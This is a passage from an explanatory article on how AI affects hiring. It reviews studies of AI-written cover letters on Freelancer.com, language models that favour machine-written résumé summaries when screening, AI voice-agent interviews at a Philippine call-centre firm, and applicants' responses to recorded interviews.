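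The table compares the two periods. Apart from the number of applications, the later figures come from jobs posted after March 26, 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped as much as a clearly better letter | $26 | $11 to $15 |
| Change in letter score when an applicant took twice as long | +0.6 | −0.7 (letters written with the site's tool) |

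"Clearly better" here means one standard deviation higher. Scores were more spread out in the later period, so the dollar amount per point fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3.

Galdin and Silbert estimated that the letter score had a correlation of 0.55 with a worker's ability before ChatGPT. They inferred ability from the prices workers asked and the time they took. They did not estimate this correlation for the later period, but by then a hired worker's letter no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

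Among applicants who used the site's AI tool, those who took longer even tended to score lower. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a second study of Freelancer.com, offers a possible reason. Most people sent the AI's draft with few or no changes, while those who had previously written better letters spent more time editing. Employers can therefore no longer assume that the sender of a well-tailored letter put much effort into it.

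To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without letters. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Ratings and other visible facts about workers explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers had little other information to judge it by. Able workers also tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when employers chose mainly by price.

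Average wages fell by 5% in the simulation, and workers as a whole were 4% worse off. Employers were slightly better off, because lower prices more than made up for weaker hires. Able applicants bore most of the loss, and employers had little financial reason to repair the signal.

The simulation probably overstates the change so far, since employers still gave some weight to letters in 2024. *Signaling in the Age of AI* found that employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation on the site, which is harder to fake. But newcomers have no reputation there, just as first-time borrowers have little credit history. People who had never been hired on the site sent 21% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's later period.

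Experiments by Bo Cowgill and his co-authors found that AI writing reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4% to 9%, according to Columbia Business School. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more.

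Emma Wiles and colleagues found that people were more likely to be hired when software helped them write their résumés. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that such findings conflict with the signalling theory. If clumsy writing had kept employers from recognizing good workers, help with writing would make applications more informative. Whether this help does more good than harm therefore depends on whether applicants write poorly because they lack ability or only because they lack practice.

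### Language models reading their own prose

When an applicant uses a language model to write a résumé, the employer may also use one to screen it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives the applicant an advantage. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common, removed the opening summary from each, and had several models write a new one from the rest. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. Both summaries described the same person, so the choice depended only on the writing.

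After the researchers accounted for measurable features of writing quality, the five larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. The bias is how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the human one, so GPT-4o, at 82%, chose its own about 91% of the time. Three of the models favoured their own summaries even where human readers had preferred the original. The bias was weaker but still present when the models only polished the existing summaries.

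Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates competed for four interviews, with a human and an AI version of each résumé. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, and their advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

The name "self-preference" may be slightly inaccurate, because much of the advantage may come from a general preference for machine-written prose. When models compared their own text with another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. If the preference is general, an applicant would benefit from using almost any good model and wouldn't need to guess which one the employer used.

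Telling the models to ignore who had written a résumé reduced the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Meta's LLaMA 3.3. Taking a majority vote with two small models that had little or no such bias reduced it to 30% and 23%. Even two extra voters choosing at random would have halved the bias, so a less biased vote could still be a poor way to choose employees.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and were given only the summaries, without a job description. Newer models reading whole applications may behave differently. But as long as a preference of this kind remains, applicants who do their own writing will be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the job.

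### An interviewer that keeps to the list

Résumés and letters are weaker evidence about applicants because they can be prepared in advance, with help. In an interview, the employer can ask for something the applicant didn't prepare. Jabarian and Henkel tested whether an AI could conduct such interviews, in the largest experiment of this kind discussed here.

PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, which paid about $280 to $435 a month. Of the eligible applicants, the researchers randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let another 13,396 choose. The AI identified itself as an AI at the start of the call. Applicants then took a test of language and reasoning. They knew that a human recruiter would review the interview and the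 test and decide whether to make an offer.

About 97 of every 1,000 applicants interviewed by AI received an offer, compared with about 87 of every 1,000 interviewed by a human, an increase of 12%. Those interviewed by AI were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to start and stay for a month. Much of this reflects the larger number of offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were still 6% more likely to be employed a month later, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to people unsuited to the work. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in their September revision that the people hired were no less productive.

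Most of the company's recruiters (61%) had predicted that AI interviews would be worse. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to consistency. Human and AI interviewers worked from the same guide of up to 14 topics, but the AI covered more of them on average, and applicants' answers contained more of what recruiters looked for. When an AI had asked the questions, recruiters also relied more on the language test and less on the interview, which may explain part of the result.

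Given the choice, 78% of applicants preferred the AI, and these applicants had lower test scores. In a survey completed by only 14% of the people invited, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. The voice agent had technical trouble in 7% of interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews.

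The results cover one company, one kind of job and one month of employment. A month matters to call centres because they lose workers so quickly, but it is little evidence of how a career will go. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs that firms fill in large numbers. He took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

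*Better Together* (2025) offers some supporting evidence from hiring for early-career technical jobs. Candidates chosen with information from an AI interview passed the final human interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen by résumé.

### Applicants who don't press record

Avery and colleagues randomly assigned interview formats to over 3,000 people applying for American jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators. Having to record answers alone reduced the share who continued by 53%, while a live online interview reduced it by 20%. The recorded format put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. A follow-up experiment suggested that people saw the recorded format as less fair and assumed it meant they had more competitors.

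Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored 1,019 of the interviews. A shortlist based on the AI's scores would have had a share of women over 10 percentage points higher than one based on the recruiters' scores, and a share of people from underrepresented racial minorities over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting who would be doing well a year later. The recruiters' judgments varied with the time of day, like those of the Chinese loan officers before dinner, and the first answer influenced how they scored the rest.

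This is strong evidence against trusting a recruiter's impression, but the outcome measured was success in the job market, based on employment and seniority, not performance at work. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool. If other employers used it to choose among the same applicants, its scores would predict who got hired partly because they influenced those hiring decisions. The gains for women on the shortlist also apply only to those who completed the interview.

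### Hidden traits and missing friends

Cheap interviews let employers consider more people who have no friend at the company. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) includes records from a firm that uses AI interviews. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but 44% for those posted in August, when more people came directly or through searches and advertisements. The records don't show that the AI caused this change or that these applicants got the jobs.

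A referral carries informal knowledge because someone who has worked with the applicant can vouch for her. If the vegetable trader applied to a call centre where she knew nobody, she would have no referral. A good question about her past work would let her explain how she kept paying her supplier through a bad season, which no résumé filter would have checked for. But if she believes the software rewards only logic, she might talk about her account books and leave out how she calms an angry customer.

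The evidence for the gain is stronger than the evidence for the loss, but neither is quite the evidence needed. Jabarian and Henkel followed people into jobs, but they compared AI interviewers with human ones and did not compare interviews with referrals. Only 19% of their applications came through referrals. Goergen and colleagues measured how people described themselves, but did not follow anyone into a job to see whether employers had chosen worse.

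The two findings are also compatible. The Philippine applicants knew that a person would decide, and in Goergen and colleagues' study, knowing this roughly halved the change in self-presentation. The Philippine applicants also had to talk about their own experience and answer follow-up questions, and such answers are harder to adjust than a number on a scale. An employer who asks people to rate themselves and lets software choose has neither safeguard and should expect more distortion.
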